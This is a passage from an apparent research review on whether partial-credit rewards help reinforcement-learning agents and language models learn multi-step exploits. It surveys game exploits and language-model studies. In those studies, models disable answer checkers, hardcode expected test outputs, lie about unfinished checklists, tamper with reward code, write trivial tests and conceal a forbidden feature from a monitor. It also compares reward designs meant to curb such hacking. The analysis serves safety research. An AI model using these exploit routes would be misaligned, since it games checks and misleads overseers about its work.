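Shaped rewards have a longer record of going wrong. In one robotics experiment, the same reward scheme produced both a useful path and several dead ends. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack one toy brick on another. The arm earned 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 centimetres and 1 for stacking it.

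When Popov and colleagues rewarded the arm only for stacking, it learned nothing. A reward for lifting the brick taught it to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick made it learn to grasp much faster, but it still never stacked anything. It learned the full task only when they also rewarded it for moving the lifted brick closer to the other one. The rewards for earlier steps could not make up for the lack of any reward between lifting and stacking. An agent would have the same problem learning an exploit with such a gap in its rewards.

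While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues ran into three failures. In one, the arm learned to hold the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it kept hold of the brick because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the third, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. The program had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and flipping it presumably raised that point far enough to earn the reward.

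The arm that kept holding its brick shows that training can get stuck at a step the correct solution requires. The arm earned 0.25 per time step while it held the brick, and would have earned 1 per time step once the brick was stacked. If a failed attempt loses the brick for good, trying to stack earns more on average only when it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Early in training the arm succeeds much less often than that, so training favours holding on.

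None of the three led to a multi-step exploit. Flipping the brick was itself an exploit, since it earned points for a grasp that never happened, but it doesn't help the arm fake a stack.

### Points that keep coming back

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from machine learning research, many from the researchers who witnessed it. Several involve intermediate points in games, and most of these are dead ends.

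| Game | What earned points | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners, a boat race | Hitting targets along the course | Circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared |
| StarCraft II, battles between small armies | Damaging enemy units or their shields | Let the shields recover, then damaged them again |
| Pokémon Red, an adventure game | Reaching screens that looked new | Stayed near animated flowers and water |
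| NetHack, a dungeon game | Killing monsters, finding gold and going deeper | Stayed on the early levels and killed monsters |

In these games the agents could keep earning points without moving on. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it still scored about 20% more than human players. In Pokémon Red, the developer removed the points for staying by the flowers by raising the threshold for what counted as a new screen. The agent then did better by exploring the rest of the map, as one would expect if it had been in a dead end.

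Minecraft is a less obvious example, because the game already has a chain of steps in which each tool helps the player make the next. OpenAI rewarded agents for obtaining the items in such a chain. One model earned the reward for an item without making it, by clicking on the item in the recipe book and closing the inventory at the right moment, so that the item appeared to be in the inventory.

If the trick had worked for one tool after another, it could have become a multi-step exploit with points at every step. But the agent couldn't use an item it hadn't really made, so without a real crafting table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe or reach the later rewards that depend on one. Another version of the model, trained further on the opening minutes of human play, did not get stuck on the trick. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned to reach the later rewards would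 give up the trick even if it found it again, because the trick loses more reward than it gains.

### From noise to a radio

The clearest example of intermediate points leading to a larger exploit comes from an evolutionary algorithm, not reinforcement learning. In a 2002 experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, Bird and Layzell used one to design an electronic circuit that would produce a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs to keep time.

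The scoring function gave a circuit credit for producing any measurable signal, for getting close to the right frequency and for keeping it steady. Because any signal earned credit, even a circuit that produced random noise would score something, and the algorithm could then refine the noise into a regular wave.

Instead, the algorithm built a radio receiver. The tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial and picked up signals from nearby computers, which the circuit amplified. These signals were steady enough over the two milliseconds of each measurement to earn a nearly perfect score. Bird and Layzell concluded that evolution had taken advantage of the reward for amplifiers. Amplifying noise earned a circuit a few points even when the noise was not steady enough for a high score.

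This is the pattern that the argument about partial credit predicts. An early step earned points and was useful for the exploit, and the final result scored far more than that step alone. However, Bird and Layzell report no comparison with an otherwise identical scoring function that gave no credit for noise. As with the digital organisms described earlier, the result may also not apply to training a single policy.

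### Honest skills that an exploit can use

A hide-and-seek experiment from 2020, also in *AI Finds A Way*, rewarded honest behaviour that later became part of an exploit. Two teams of agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, the reward depended on whether the seekers found the hiders. The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps. Much later, the seekers began to push a box up to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulation mistakenly let agents push themselves along even when they were not touching the ground.

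The final trick takes several steps. The agents had already learned two of them, moving boxes and climbing ramps, because these skills earned reward by legitimately beating earlier opponents. The designers gave no partial credit for these skills, and no experiment tested whether the seekers would have found the trick without them. Still, the case shows that rewarding honest progress can help an agent learn an exploit if both require the same skill. For example, a coding agent that earns points for finding and running the right tests also learns where the tests are.

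### A hallucinated Oracle

The case in reinforcement learning that most resembles points leading an agent to an exploit comes from NetHack. In the Oracle task, an agent earns 50 points for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in a dungeon full of monsters. Agents made no progress with this reward alone or with an added reward for novelty.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added another source of points in *Motif*. NetHack often displays a short message about what just happened, such as the death of a monster. The team had a language model, Llama 2, choose the better message from each of many pairs, then trained a reward model on its choices. An agent earned points for events of the kind Llama 2 had chosen, with fewer points each time a message repeated. With both kinds of reward, the agents completed the Oracle task in about 30% of attempts, though Dharna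 and colleagues later gave the figure as 40%.

The agents stayed on the first level instead of finding the Oracle. They looked for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it. Eating it causes hallucinations, which make every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance. Sooner or later a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted this as finding the Oracle.

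This exploit has several necessary steps, and at least one of them, killing a monster, probably earned points. Klissarov and colleagues list killing a monster among the positive events that the messages describe, and agents trained on the message reward alone killed more monsters than agents trained on the game's score. None of the earlier methods had found the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues call the general effect "misalignment by composition", in which a helpful extra reward and a task reward together produce behaviour that neither was meant to encourage.

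The message reward also made agents better at surviving, and an agent that lives longer and fights more will come across more of the game's rare events. This could also explain how the agents found the trick. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that the extra reward had improved exploration in general. If so, the points helped the agents come across hallucination by chance, rather than by rewarding the steps that led to it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by withholding only the points for killing and eating yellow molds. If the agents still found the trick about as often, the credit for those steps would not have mattered.

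Agents can also find an exploit without any intermediate points. In an early experiment with the same StarCraft II battles, the researchers trained agents without a shaped reward, and the rewards rose as hoped. When they looked at the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area where the training software controlled them. The game's own computer player then took over the units and played well enough to win.

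## Whether language models need rewarded steps to find an exploit

A language model may have learned an entire exploit before reinforcement learning begins, because its training text includes discussions of test runners, graders and ways around them. It may also work one out during a single attempt by reading files, trying things and reasoning about the results. In either case, the model could be far more likely to complete the exploit than a policy that must find each of k steps by chance, with probability p per step and p^k overall. A binary reward could then reinforce the whole exploit without rewarding any of the steps separately.

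### What a starting rate of one in a thousand changes

The four-step exploit in the earlier example appears once in 160,000 attempts. The table shows what happens if a model produces the whole exploit more often. The last column assumes a training run of 786,432 attempts, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, and an exploit that works on every task.

| Rate of the whole exploit before training | Groups of 16 that contain it | Expected appearances in the run |
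|---|---|---|
| 1 in 160,000 | 0.01% | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 79 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 786 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 7,864 |

Finding the exploit took about 80 attempts when every step earned credit. If the model produces the exploit once in 1,000 attempts, a binary reward requires only 12.5 times as many attempts as that, and if it does so once in 100, the two rewards require almost the same number. Each update in that run used 1,024 attempts, so an exploit produced once in 1,000 attempts would appear about once per update.

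The small model with logits gives a similar result. If the whole exploit is one choice with a single logit and a starting probability of one in 1,000, raising that probability to one in 16 under a binary reward takes about 1,000 units of training. The earlier figures were 46,000 for four independent steps under a binary reward and 100 with credit for each step. Partial credit would therefore still make learning about ten times faster, but the policy would reach one in 16 without it.

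The exploit has to work on many tasks. If it worked on only one problem in that run, a rate of one in 1,000 would give it a 20% chance of appearing even once.

### How often models already produce a whole exploit

On some tasks, models cheat in well over one in 1,000 attempts before training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, cheated on 3% of the short, impossible problems in *ImpossibleBench* before any training on exploitable tasks. After reinforcement learning in other coding environments that rewarded hacking, it cheated on 38%. If the initial chance of cheating were 3% on every problem, 39% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one cheat before this training. But cheating on these problems can be as simple as returning the wrong answer that a test checks for, so these rates are weak evidence about exploits with several steps.

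EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured rarer exploits in the same model. It built 1,200 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed checking program. Every problem description contained a hint, such as a log or an error message, that gave enough information to carry out the exploit. EleutherAI then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on examples of 14 kinds and tested it on 10 others. It sampled 64 attempts per problem during most of the early stages.

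After a single step of fine-tuning, when the model had hardly changed, it exploited the checker in about 0.03% of attempts. The rate rose to 1.1% during the first part of fine-tuning and eventually to 61%. Four of the ten kinds of exploit, generally the more complicated ones, appeared only after the rate for the others had risen.

The four late kinds of exploit covered 62 problems, so there were about 4,000 attempts at each early stage. Finding no exploit in 4,000 independent attempts shows only that the rate is probably below one in 1,300. The true rate could be one in 2,000, high enough for a large training run to find the exploit easily, or one in a billion, which is too low, so tests of this size can't show whether an exploit needs partial credit.

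The model also didn't seem to use prior knowledge in its early exploits. EleutherAI searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At one early stage, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits came from reasoning that contained no such words, compared with 16.7% of 192 at a later stage. The model seems to have exploited the checkers by accident at first and on purpose later. A binary reward reinforces accidental exploits as readily as planned ones, which supports the objection for simple exploits. This supports the objection less for exploits with several steps, because all the accidents would have to happen in the same attempt, and their probabilities multiply again.

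Agents in ordinary training also find exploits that nobody planted. *Maco-RL* (2026), a project on training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models recovered the reference solution from places such as a codebase's version history or leftover copies of the code. In one coding environment during an early run, they did this in 12.3% of all attempts and 42.8% of attempts that earned a positive reward. Looking through files is a normal part of debugging, so an agent will do it often without being rewarded for it. The project removed the leaks and protected the test files. A rate from one run doesn't show whether the agents tried this from the start or learned it gradually.

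### Being able to cheat and trying to

A model can know how to cheat and still hardly ever do it. The rate that matters for training is roughly

P(whole exploit) = P(tries to exploit) × P(succeeds, given that it tries)

and prior knowledge raises mainly the second factor. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows how far apart the two can be. In this earlier project, the group fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 other kinds. When the instructions asked for exploits, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b both found about 35% of them. Without the request, gpt-oss-20b still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen3-32B fewer than 5%. If success depends only on trying, gpt-oss-20b tried on about 70% of the problems and Qwen3-32B on 14% at most.

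Before these fine-tuning experiments, EleutherAI had tried to teach 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models to exploit the same kind of problem through reinforcement learning alone. The group varied the mix of exploits, the training settings and the number of turns, but the models learned to exploit very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that inadequate tests had missed.

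This is a problem for the objection, because the hints had already supplied the knowledge. But partial credit may not have helped either. If a model rarely tries to exploit anything, it will earn points for the later steps of an exploit just as rarely as for the whole. Partial credit would help most if it rewarded a first step that the model already takes for other reasons, such as opening a file while debugging.

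### A few cheating examples before training

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, through specially written documents or through the prompt, and then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments, where the cheats worked. The model learned to use them. The researchers mainly wanted to see what else the model would do afterwards. Because they had provided the exploits, the experiment can't show whether the model would have found them on its own.

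*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much prior knowledge a model needs to find an exploit. The model plays an arithmetic game in which it must combine numbers to reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the program that checks the answer, and it can edit both. It can cheat by rewriting the problem to fit an easy answer or by making the program accept any answer. Training used GRPO with a binary reward, plus some points for correct formatting.

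Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the others got better at the arithmetic. Khalifa and colleagues then collected solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. About 1.2% of these were cheats. o4-mini had produced them unprompted, typically when it could not find a solution. Fine-tuning on this set before reinforcement learning changed the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning. By the end, it cheated in 96% of attempts when it always chose its most probable output, and in 85% with ordinary sampling.

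When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from the examples and repeated the training, the same model's cheating stayed near zero throughout, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The exploit and the reward were the same in both runs, so the difference in cheating came from about 190 examples. No step of the exploit earned credit on its own.

In another test, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. A higher share generally led models to start cheating earlier. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% in all three cases, although it had stayed below 20% after training on the larger set with 1.2% cheats. The larger set contained more cheats (about 190, against 100 in the 5% version), so the proportion seems to matter more than the number.

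The examples also determined which exploit the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen examples, almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never did this and instead changed the target to match a sum it could compute.

Some of the effect carried over to exploits not in the examples. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing programs that Khalifa and colleagues counted as cheats rose from 3% to 38% after both stages of training. Most of the cheats stored the expected answers to visible tests, a trick unrelated to disabling a check.

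Prior examples of an exploit are an alternative to rewarded steps, because they make the whole exploit common enough for a binary reward to reinforce it. But they don't always work, and Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat even after seeing them. Every exploit in *Countdown-Code* also fits into a single response, and Khalifa and colleagues leave cheating over many turns to later research.

### Finding an exploit within one attempt

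An agent that takes many actions can also retry. Suppose that a failed step doesn't spoil the attempt and that the agent can tell when a step has worked. The chance of completing the step within m tries is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If each try at a step succeeds with probability p = 0.05, an agent that gets ten tries at each step has a 40% chance of completing that step. It then completes all four steps in 2.6% of its attempts, or about one in 39, compared with one in 160,000 if it gets only one try at each step. Feedback during the attempt helps in the same way as partial credit, because the agent no longer has to get every step right at once, and it helps even if the training reward is binary. For example, an agent that runs the tests and sees that seven out of ten passed can use that result as a sign of progress, whether or not those seven passes earn any reward.

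McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of feedback within an attempt in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. In one task, a user asks a model to confirm that everyone has completed a checklist before an expensive experiment, but some of the model's own items are unfinished. The model earns 1 if it reports the list as complete and −1 if it tells the truth, with no intermediate reward.

In 10,000 separate attempts, gpt-4o-mini never lied about the list. McKee-Reid and colleagues then let it try several times in a row, showing it its score after each attempt and asking it to reflect on how to do better. It lied in 2% of these sequences. Extra tries alone don't explain the increase, because with no lies in 10,000 attempts, ten independent attempts would probably produce one less than 0.3% of the time. More capable models lied much more often, up to 97% of the time. These were models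 from 2024, and this part of the study involved no training.

Reflection helped on all the simpler tasks but not on the hardest one, in which the model had to alter the code that calculated its own reward. That exploit takes more steps, since the model must read two files, change the reward calculation and get past a test designed to catch the change. Neither gpt-4o-mini nor gpt-4o managed this within a single sequence of attempts.

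### Trivial tests, learned by degrees

The most detailed evidence of a language model learning a multi-step exploit through training comes from Farquhar and colleagues. In the set-up described earlier, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that has to pass them. They trained it on 649 problems with ten random seeds. The model could already solve most of the problems, so to leave room for improvement, they told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think the prompt subtly affected what the model explored.

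Early on, the model's tests were mostly correct, but its programs had obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, its programs had improved but its tests had become narrow. For a problem about capitalising the words in a sentence, its test inputs were all single words or empty. After about 500 steps, it typically repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote a wrong program that passed it. Later, it settled on programs that always returned the same value.

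Of the two rewards described earlier, the one for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the one for the program. The program reward also included a penalty of 0.002 points per character of code. A made-up example shows which reward favored the exploit. The honest attempt has ten varied tests, one with a wrong expected answer, and a correct program of 200 characters. The exploit has ten copies of a trivial test and a useless program of 50 characters.

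| Part of the reward | Honest attempt | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and correctness of the tests | 0.093 | 0.100 |
| Fraction of its own tests passed | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| Penalty for length | −0.400 | −0.100 |
| Total | 0.593 | 1.000 |

Only 0.007 of the difference comes from the first reward, which is slightly higher for trivial tests because they are easier to get right. This reward does not depend on whether the tests cover the problem. The advantage of writing trivial tests comes almost entirely from the second reward, which the model receives only after it has written the program. In this example, most of that advantage is due to the length penalty, and Farquhar and colleagues also think the penalty strengthened the exploit.

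A second version of the model trained on the same points, but each step learned only from its own reward. This version also sampled some of the exploit's steps, yet it kept writing varied tests and did much better on held-out tests. So the original model learned to write trivial tests from the later reward, which ordinary training also applies to the first step, and not from the partial credit for that step.

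But the second reward was also graded, which may have made the gradual change possible. Suppose a faulty program passes each varied test half the time and each trivial one 90% of the time, independently. Replacing one varied test with a trivial one raises the expected pass rate by 0.04. If the reward required all ten tests to pass, the same replacement would raise its expected value by only 0.0008, because the program would still fail at least one of the other nine almost every time. Real test results are strongly correlated, since a correct program passes everything, so the difference between the two rewards would be smaller than in this example. Once the ten tests are copies of one another, they pass or fail together and the two rewards are the same. Farquhar and colleagues did not try an all-or-nothing version, so how much the graded reward helped is unknown.

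### A loan decision that improved in two stages

Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment shows that a model can learn an exploit in stages even if the final reward is binary. The model first summarises a made-up loan application and then decides whether to accept it, seeing only its own summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises summaries that mention it. But they built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predict it in 70% of cases. The model earns 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so without using nationality it can earn at most 0.4 on average.

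With ordinary training, the model exceeded this limit while the monitor penalised almost nothing. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's decisions became much less accurate, confirming that it was using nationality.

To test whether this required both steps to work together, Farquhar and colleagues also gave the summaries to a copy of the original model that had not been trained on the task. With summaries from early in training, the copy made decisions almost as good as the trained model's, so the first exploit changed only the summaries and relied on how the original model already tended to react. With later summaries, the trained model did considerably better than the copy, so the two steps had adapted to each other. The researchers call the early version a single-step exploit and the later one a multi-step exploit.

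The reward gave no credit for an incomplete exploit. But a summary that makes a correct decision slightly more likely earns a slightly higher reward on average, even if each decision earns only 1 or −1. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, for example, the expected reward rises from 0.4 to 0.5. A model can therefore gradually learn an exploit that works some of the time, even under a binary reward. Partial credit matters more for exploits that fail completely until the last step is in place, such as tampering with a script that accepts only a correct change.

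In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so that the model would have earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. The model still used nationality without mentioning it, much as it did with the correct sign. They suspect that it tended to avoid the subject even before training. If so, what the model was inclined to try mattered more than the reward for the first step.

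### From flattery to tampering

An older idea is that learning simple exploits could lead a model to worse ones. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of exploitable tasks. McKee-Reid and colleagues describe the model as progressing from flattering users to more serious deception, including tampering with its own reward, though such tampering was rare.

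McKee-Reid and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small scale with gpt-4o-mini. The model had to agree with a user's philosophical views, then praise bad poetry, and then lie about the checklist in two versions of that task. For each task in turn, they sampled attempts, kept those whose score reached a threshold, and fine-tuned the model on them. They did not train the model on the final task, in which it could tamper with the reward calculation.

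When the training examples came from single attempts, two of three runs stopped after the poetry task because they produced fewer than ten successful examples for the next task. The third run completed all four training tasks, but the model never tampered with its reward. When the researchers collected the examples from sequences of attempts with reflection, with the same limit on generated text, the model tampered in two of three runs, though very rarely. With one model and three runs per method, the difference could be due to chance.

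A series of tasks like this differs from partial credit. Each task rewards its own complete exploit, and the model has to generalise from one exploit to another, because agreeing with a philosopher is not a step in changing a reward calculation. Partial credit rewards part of an exploit on the same task where the whole exploit will eventually work, so the policy can build on what it has already done there. Both could occur together, and using binary rewards everywhere would remove only the partial credit.

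### A comparison that would test the question directly

To learn whether models need rewarded steps, researchers would have to vary only how many steps of a multi-step exploit earn points, keeping the exploit, the task and the model the same. None of the experiments above does this. Wong and colleagues compared a graded reward with a binary one, but their exploit takes a single step. Khalifa and colleagues varied the model's prior knowledge and kept the reward the same. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* varies how many tasks an agent has to complete in a chain, but it tests models without training them.

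Farquhar and colleagues came closer, though they trained an agent in a 16-square grid world rather than a language model. The agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the episode ends as soon as a camera sees this. The agent can earn 2 if it first pushes one box in front of the camera to block its view, then pushes both boxes into the hole. Blocking the camera earns nothing, and each move subtracts 0.01 from the reward. With ordinary PPO training, the agent still learned to block the camera, so exploration can evidently find an unrewarded step in a world this small.

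They also built versions in which the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. An agent then had to plan further ahead before it learned the exploit. But they computed the agents' behaviour with a method that considers every possible move, so the agents never had to find the exploit by chance. The points for each step also stayed the same.

A direct test could use a coding environment with a four-step exploit and three rewards: one that gives points only for the complete exploit, one that also gives points for each step, and one that gives the same number of points only for honest progress. If the policy learned the exploit only under the second reward, rewarding the steps would have made it learnable. If it also learned the exploit under the first, comparing the two would show how much training time the extra points saved. Researchers would also have to measure how often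 the model produces the whole exploit before training. If it did so once in 100 attempts, the first two rewards would probably give similar results, even if partial credit made a large difference for exploits the model didn't already know.

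## Whether reward design can keep partial credit and remove the path

Researchers have proposed several ways to give partial credit without the exploitation that often comes with it. Most aim to stop a model from collecting easy points, and their tests measure accuracy or answer quality, not whether a model assembles an exploit from several steps. But the rules are simple enough to apply to the earlier four-step exploit, in which each step appears in one attempt out of twenty and the complete exploit earns a reward of 1. Finding it takes about 80 attempts if every step earns credit and 160,000 if only the last one does.

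### Points that the policy has to give back

The oldest of these designs gives points for progress and takes them back before the attempt ends. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how close the state seems to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

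where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. They proved that adding F never changes which policies are best, whatever potential the designer chooses. Any other bonus for moving between states can change the best policy in some tasks.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles because it earned points for heading towards a goal and lost none for heading away. If the extra points are based on a potential function and γ = 1, the agent loses exactly as many points by moving away as it earned by moving closer. The extra points around any loop therefore sum to zero, as teaching slides from Brown University (2024) explain.

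For the four-step exploit, let γ be 1 and the potential be 0 at the start, 0.25 after the first step, 0.5 after the second and 0.75 after the third. The potential must also be 0 at the end of every attempt, however far it got.

| Steps completed | Points along the way | Taken back at the end | Base reward | Total | Total with ordinary partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
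| 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extra points cancel in every row, so a policy gains nothing by settling on an early step, but the complete exploit still earns 1. The theorem applies to any best policy, honest or not, so if tampering earned more than honest work before the designer added the potential, it still does afterwards.

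The policy may also learn the exploit sooner. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these extra points makes the same updates as one that gets no extra points but starts with the potential as its estimate of future reward. If the potential rises along the steps of an exploit, the agent's initial estimates favor those steps. The reward for crossing lasers that helped Molinghen and Lenaerts's agents find the exit was shaping of this kind, and nothing in the method limits this help to routes the designer wants.

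### When training sees only the total

A final pass rate of K/N may look like the same thing, with the fraction of tests passed as the potential. The difference is in the last payment. With γ = 1, the extra points over a whole attempt sum to

Φ(end) − Φ(start)

Setting the final potential to 0 makes this sum the same for every attempt at a task. A pass rate leaves the final potential at K/N, so the policy keeps its points. This can change the best policy, as in the earlier example where writing a brute-force program earns more reward than attempting a correct algorithm, which often fails.

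Taking the points back removes the training signal from partial progress in methods such as GRPO and RLOO, which usually compare only the totals of whole attempts. If 16 attempts complete between zero and three steps of a task, their totals with the potential are all 0, as they would be under a binary reward, and the policy learns nothing. Giving each step its own advantage, based on all the rewards from that step to the end, doesn't restore the signal. The extra points from state s onwards sum to −Φ(s), which depends only on s and not on what the policy did next. They therefore act as a baseline, which can reduce noise but doesn't change the average direction of the updates.

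Potential-based shaping can speed up learning only in methods that credit a step before the attempt has ended, for instance by using a learned estimate of future reward. If a developer compares whole attempts, the shaping would give no partial credit to either honest steps or the steps of an exploit.

### Bounded rewards for reasoning steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to apply similar ideas to language models. A model received a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems, plus points from a second model that scored each reasoning step. The first model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. One solution earned 146.42 points, although no step could score more than 1.

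Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. If qₖ is the score of step k, clipping replaces it with

min(qₖ − η, 0)

where η is a threshold. A good step now earns 0 and a poor one loses points, so extra steps can't raise the total. The second remedy, Delta, gives each step the difference qₖ − qₖ₊₁ between its own score and the next one. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last gets nothing beyond the reward for the answer. The differences cancel when added up, leaving only q₁, however many steps the model writes.

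The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct when it always chose its most probable output.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Correct answers only | 30.6 |
| With raw step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2 |
| With clipped step scores | 30.3 |
| With Delta | 30.7 |
| With both | 31.4 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but even together they improved on the plain reward for correct answers by less than a point. They also deal only with a policy that collects reward by repetition. The reward for the final answer still reinforces every step before it, so if a model could earn that reward by cheating, training would also reinforce the steps that prepared for the cheating.

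### Criteria that count only together

Another approach changes how the points add up. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the pattern that Mahmoud and colleagues had found, in which training on a rubric raised rubric scores while the answers got worse. It puts the blame on adding up criteria separately. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

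group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + …) / (W₁ + W₂ + …)

Here each q is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise, G is a group's score, and W is the total weight of its criteria. A language model forms the groups once, before training, and rewrites each as a single description. It also adds a failure clause specifying something that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care.

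For an exploit whose four tricks each satisfy one criterion, the effect depends on where the tricks fall.

| Grouping of the four criteria | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| Each in its own group | 80 |
| Two groups of two | 800 |
| One group of three and one alone | 8,020 |
| All in one group | 160,000 |

But grouping can increase the reward for a trick. If a group contains three criteria of equal weight and the policy honestly meets two of them 90% of the time each, faking the third earns the weight of all three in 81% of attempts. The average reward from the trick is then 2.4 times what it would be under a plain sum. Grouping therefore discourages isolated tricks but encourages those that supply the last missing piece of otherwise honest work.

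The experiments used Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions. Coverage is the score on the kind of criteria used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Each result for a trained model is an average over three runs.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
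| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with four levels of credit per group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 33.5 | 36.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 34.9 | 36.7 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost under the weighted sum. Halving the length limit in training made answers 42% shorter but recovered only about one point, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. On a question about a baby with a fever, the model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric model wrote 5,300 and met both.

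All the trained models remained far below the untrained one on appropriateness. Points still add up across groups, so a model can gain by adding material to satisfy another group. ProRubric recovered more than word-for-word grouping did on science questions, where the wording of the criteria also mattered.

Giving credit only when a whole group is satisfied may not explain the improvement, because partial credit within each group worked about as well, as did a single overall score from the judge. Strict grouping also has the usual drawback of a binary reward. With everything in one group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers got identical rewards, so the model learned nothing from them.

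### Dropping criteria at random

Instead of grouping criteria, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, hide some of them at each training step. The reward is

(m₁w₁s₁ + … + mₖwₖsₖ) / (m₁w₁ + … + mₖwₖ)

where s is the score on a criterion, w its weight, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. All the answers to the same prompt face the same selection, so their scores remain comparable. The idea is that a policy can't rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion if that criterion keeps disappearing.

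Yang and colleagues compared scores from the judge used in training, GPT-4o-mini, with those from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from other sources. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over training steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 57.4 |

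Dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline in scores. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. On medical questions, the result was half a point worse with 60% of the criteria dropped than with none dropped, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered.

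Dropout removes little of the path to an exploit. If each criterion counts with probability 1 − f, its average contribution to the difference between an attempt's score and its group's is multiplied by 1 − f. With f at 50% in a long rubric, each of the four tricks has to appear about twice as often before it earns points, so the expected number of attempts rises from 80 to roughly 160. The extra noise may slow learning further. Yang and colleagues suggest, only as intuition, that the noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion, which would include an attempt with a single trick.

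In the medical runs, the model trained with half the criteria dropped still earned 97.6% of the full rubric's points from the training judge, compared with 98.0% without dropout. If some of those points had rewarded the steps of an exploit, the model would probably have learned those steps too.

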